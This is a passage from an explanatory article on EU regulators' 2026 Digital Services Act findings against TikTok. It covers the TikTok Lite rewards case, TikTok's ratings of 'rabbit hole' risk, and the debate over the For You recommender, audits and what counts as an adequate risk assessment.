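On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment it should have completed before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, which it feared could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok replied that the rewards were not available to anyone under 18 and that it limited daily video-watching tasks, but the Commission doubted that TikTok's age checks worked. On 24 April TikTok voluntarily suspended the rewards in the EU. In August it made a binding commitment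 to withdraw them permanently and not to launch a similar programme to get round the withdrawal.

Rewards of this kind also make viewing data a less reliable measure of interest. Someone who watches a video for a voucher leaves the same record as someone who enjoys it, so a recommender that learned from these views would treat both as signs of interest.

The case showed that the Commission could act within days. But because it ended in a commitment, it did not settle what counts as a "critical impact" or what an assessment before launch should contain. The case was also unusually easy to spot, because TikTok had launched a new app that paid people to watch. A change to the weights in the For You score might affect far more people, and outsiders might never learn that there was a change to assess.

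### How TikTok describes the risk

TikTok's published assessment for 2025 discusses rabbit holes under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines it in detail. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video follows TikTok's rules. It also accepts that recommenders may contribute to extended use.

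The weakness is in how TikTok gets from this description to a rating. It places Concentrated Content in a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. The whole category gets one set of ratings:

| What TikTok rated | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
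| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

A reader can't tell from this how likely TikTok thinks a rabbit hole is, or whether it thinks the risk is greater for a 14-year-old than for an adult. Isola also finds little information about what the feed shows after someone watches a first video on a sensitive subject, such as how often similar videos follow and whether they become more extreme.

TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, its term for using models that are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem when repeated. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. The evidence it gives for the "Medium" rating includes how many videos it removes for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion is for videos that don't break the rules.

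Suppose TikTok has 1,000 videos about loneliness, 20 of which violate its self-harm policy. It could remove all 20 within minutes and still show a lonely teenager 40 of the other 980 in one evening. If someone watches three videos on one theme, a more useful figure would be how many of the next 50 are on the same theme, with and without dispersion. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether their feeds change.

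Similarly, ECNL (2026), a European civil liberties organisation, points out that TikTok rates the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" in the third year without showing the assessment behind the rating.

Evidence from the United States suggests that TikTok knows more than it publishes. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares TikTok's and Meta's European assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. It found significant gaps between the safeguards the companies described in the assessments and how well those safeguards worked. Lawyers look for documents that help their case, so documents from a lawsuit are not a fair sample of a company's research, but they can include test results that the assessments leave out.

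One such test may have involved dispersion. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report on an internal TikTok review of the death of Chase Nasca. Nasca, who was 16, died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld a change designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. American senators demanded an explanation in August 2026.

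A control group is the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, but this one left a very large number of people without the safeguard. If the review is accurate, TikTok had also set up a comparison between feeds with and without a safeguard, and including it would have made the company's European assessment much more informative.

### February: addictive design

The Commission began investigating TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. The investigation covered addictive design, rabbit holes, minors, advertising and researchers' access to data. The first of the 2026 findings, on 6 February, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender.

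TikTok's 2025 assessment identified extended use as a possible source of harm. But according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how its design features could harm users, and disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on TikTok at night and how often people open the app. An EU spokesperson has claimed that TikTok is by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book by failing to protect* (McNeil, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app.

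TikTok could find these indicators in its engagement logs without a survey, but they are hard to interpret. The recommender built by Agarwal and colleagues counts a return visit as a good sign, while the Commission treats very frequent returns as a possible sign of compulsion. Either interpretation could be right for a given person, particularly if a notification prompted the visit. This uncertainty gives TikTok a reason to investigate the pattern and only weakly justifies leaving it out of an assessment.

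The Commission also judged that TikTok's safeguards did not seem to work, because people can easily dismiss its screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to use its parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every means available.

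### July: minors' accounts

The second set of findings, on 24 July, was about who can see what children post. Minors can make their accounts public, which lets anyone view their videos, including people without an account. The For You feed can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

TikTok's assessment had recognised that posting videos and interacting with other people create risks for users aged 13 to 17. In its summary, the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the settings but does not identify a particular risk that TikTok failed to analyse. The Commission wants videos on minors' public accounts to be visible by default only to TikTok users the minors have accepted. Older minors could choose a wider audience within TikTok, but not outside it, and the For You feed would stop recommending minors'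 videos to others. TikTok said it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively".

The recommender may harm the person in a video even if it correctly predicts what every viewer wants. For example, a stranger who watches a 16-year-old's dance videos to the end may be getting just what he wants. Surveys of viewers and measures of their satisfaction would not reveal this harm.

### November: the For You feed

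On 6 November the Commission addressed the feed's central inference, that interacting with a video shows interest in it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services* states that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The system treats repeatedly watching or liking such videos as "positive signs of interest", according to the press release as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

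Officials told reporters that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but had not properly analysed them or set suitable safeguards. The officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Any one of these may be harmless, so a moderator reviewing them one at a time would have no reason to act.

The Commission found that all three of TikTok's measures for getting users out of rabbit holes were inadequate. Dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and choosing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission attributes this last failure to TikTok's ranking, which prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

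Some invented weights show how that could happen. Suppose a system adds one point to a theme whenever a user finishes a video on it, and subtracts ten whenever the user presses "not interested". A teenager presses the button twice, then finishes 15 sad videos that still get through. The theme is at −5 and fades from her feed. If she finishes another 15 over the next few days, it rises to +10 and comes back, although she never withdrew her request.

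The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

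The suggested changes address only part of the problem. A girl may watch a weight-loss video to the end because it makes her anxious, and a feed based on what she says she wants would be less likely to show her more. But a lonely man may want videos by other lonely people, ask for them, and feel worse after watching two hundred, even though the feed correctly identified what he wanted. He needs a limit on repetition, which dispersion is supposed to provide, but the Commission's examples of changes do not include such a limit.

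Dropping viewing time as a signal would also have drawbacks. TikTok plays one video after another, so many viewers only watch or swipe. Without viewing time, the feed would depend more on likes, shares and comments, which are rarer, and comments can be as misleading as angry replies on X. People who never press a button might get a duller feed. That could be acceptable to protect children, but it is harder to justify for adults who are happy with what they see, unless TikTok limits the change to sensitive themes.

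### What outsiders can check

Under the Act, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Nineteen companies published the first round of audits at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The auditors of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram used methods developed for financial reporting and IT controls. These methods can confirm that a company has a policy on repetitive content and a team to carry it out, but they are much less suited to finding out what a feed recommends after a teenager has watched three videos about dieting.

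A platform that fails a single duty receives a negative overall audit opinion, so the published verdicts can easily mislead. The consulting firm KPMG counted 19 platforms with a negative overall opinion, one with a positive opinion and one with a positive opinion with comments. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that most first-round opinions on risk assessment and mitigation were positive, and that only X received any negative ones. The auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard.

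Auditors also declined to give an opinion in four cases where the Commission was already investigating the company over these duties. This avoids a conflict with the regulator, but the public gets no independent opinion on the platforms whose compliance is most in doubt.

Amnesty International and its partners tested the feed more directly in a 2023 study, using automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and rewatched videos about mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos these accounts got were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as for accounts that showed no such interest. TikTok's assessment has no figure of this kind. The result shows how strongly the feed can respond to a consistent signal, but not how many real teenagers behave so consistently. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, written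 for Amnesty, Dittmer (2026) says that the Commission's findings closely match this work and a second study from 2025.

The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official said that the tests didn't need the exact algorithm, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what people see. But officials are keeping the methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The videos could have come from 20 feeds of 1,000 each, which would show a lot about how deep a rabbit hole goes, or from 1,000 feeds of 20, which would show more about how often feeds start to lead into one. TikTok can examine the evidence, but the public can't yet check it.

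Independent researchers could fill some of this gap if they had better data. But in October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was also failing in its duty to give researchers access to public data.

### What counts as adequate

The Act requires a "diligent" assessment but doesn't set out a method. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found no standard definitions, few metrics, and a different approach from each platform and auditor in the first round of assessments. One company's "Medium" risk rating therefore can't be compared with another's. TikTok also writes that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so its own threshold can change.

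Slaughter and May argue that the rules "rely on self-incrimination", because a company has to explain why its platform is dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. The argument has some merit, since a company that measures a harm carefully gives the regulator much more evidence against itself than one that writes in generalities. The February finding partly corrects this incentive to be vague, because the Commission criticised TikTok for indicators it had left out.

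A fixed list of tests would be easier to comply with, but it would soon go out of date, and companies would learn to pass it. A list written in 2022 would probably not have included TikTok Lite's rewards. As a middle course, regulators could require a few outcome measures for known risks, such as how often a feed repeats a sensitive theme, and leave the rest open. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, could promote such measures in its yearly report on systemic risks. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report as largely a compilation of what companies had written, and urges the Board to draw on research by academics and civil society.

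For now, the Commission is defining adequacy case by case. Isola expects the November findings to matter for other large platforms with similar feeds, and officials said they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok". Dittmer wants binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a law called the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Because the rule would only bar relying "solely" on these signals, a platform that added one survey answer to a score based almost entirely on viewing time might be able to argue that it complied.
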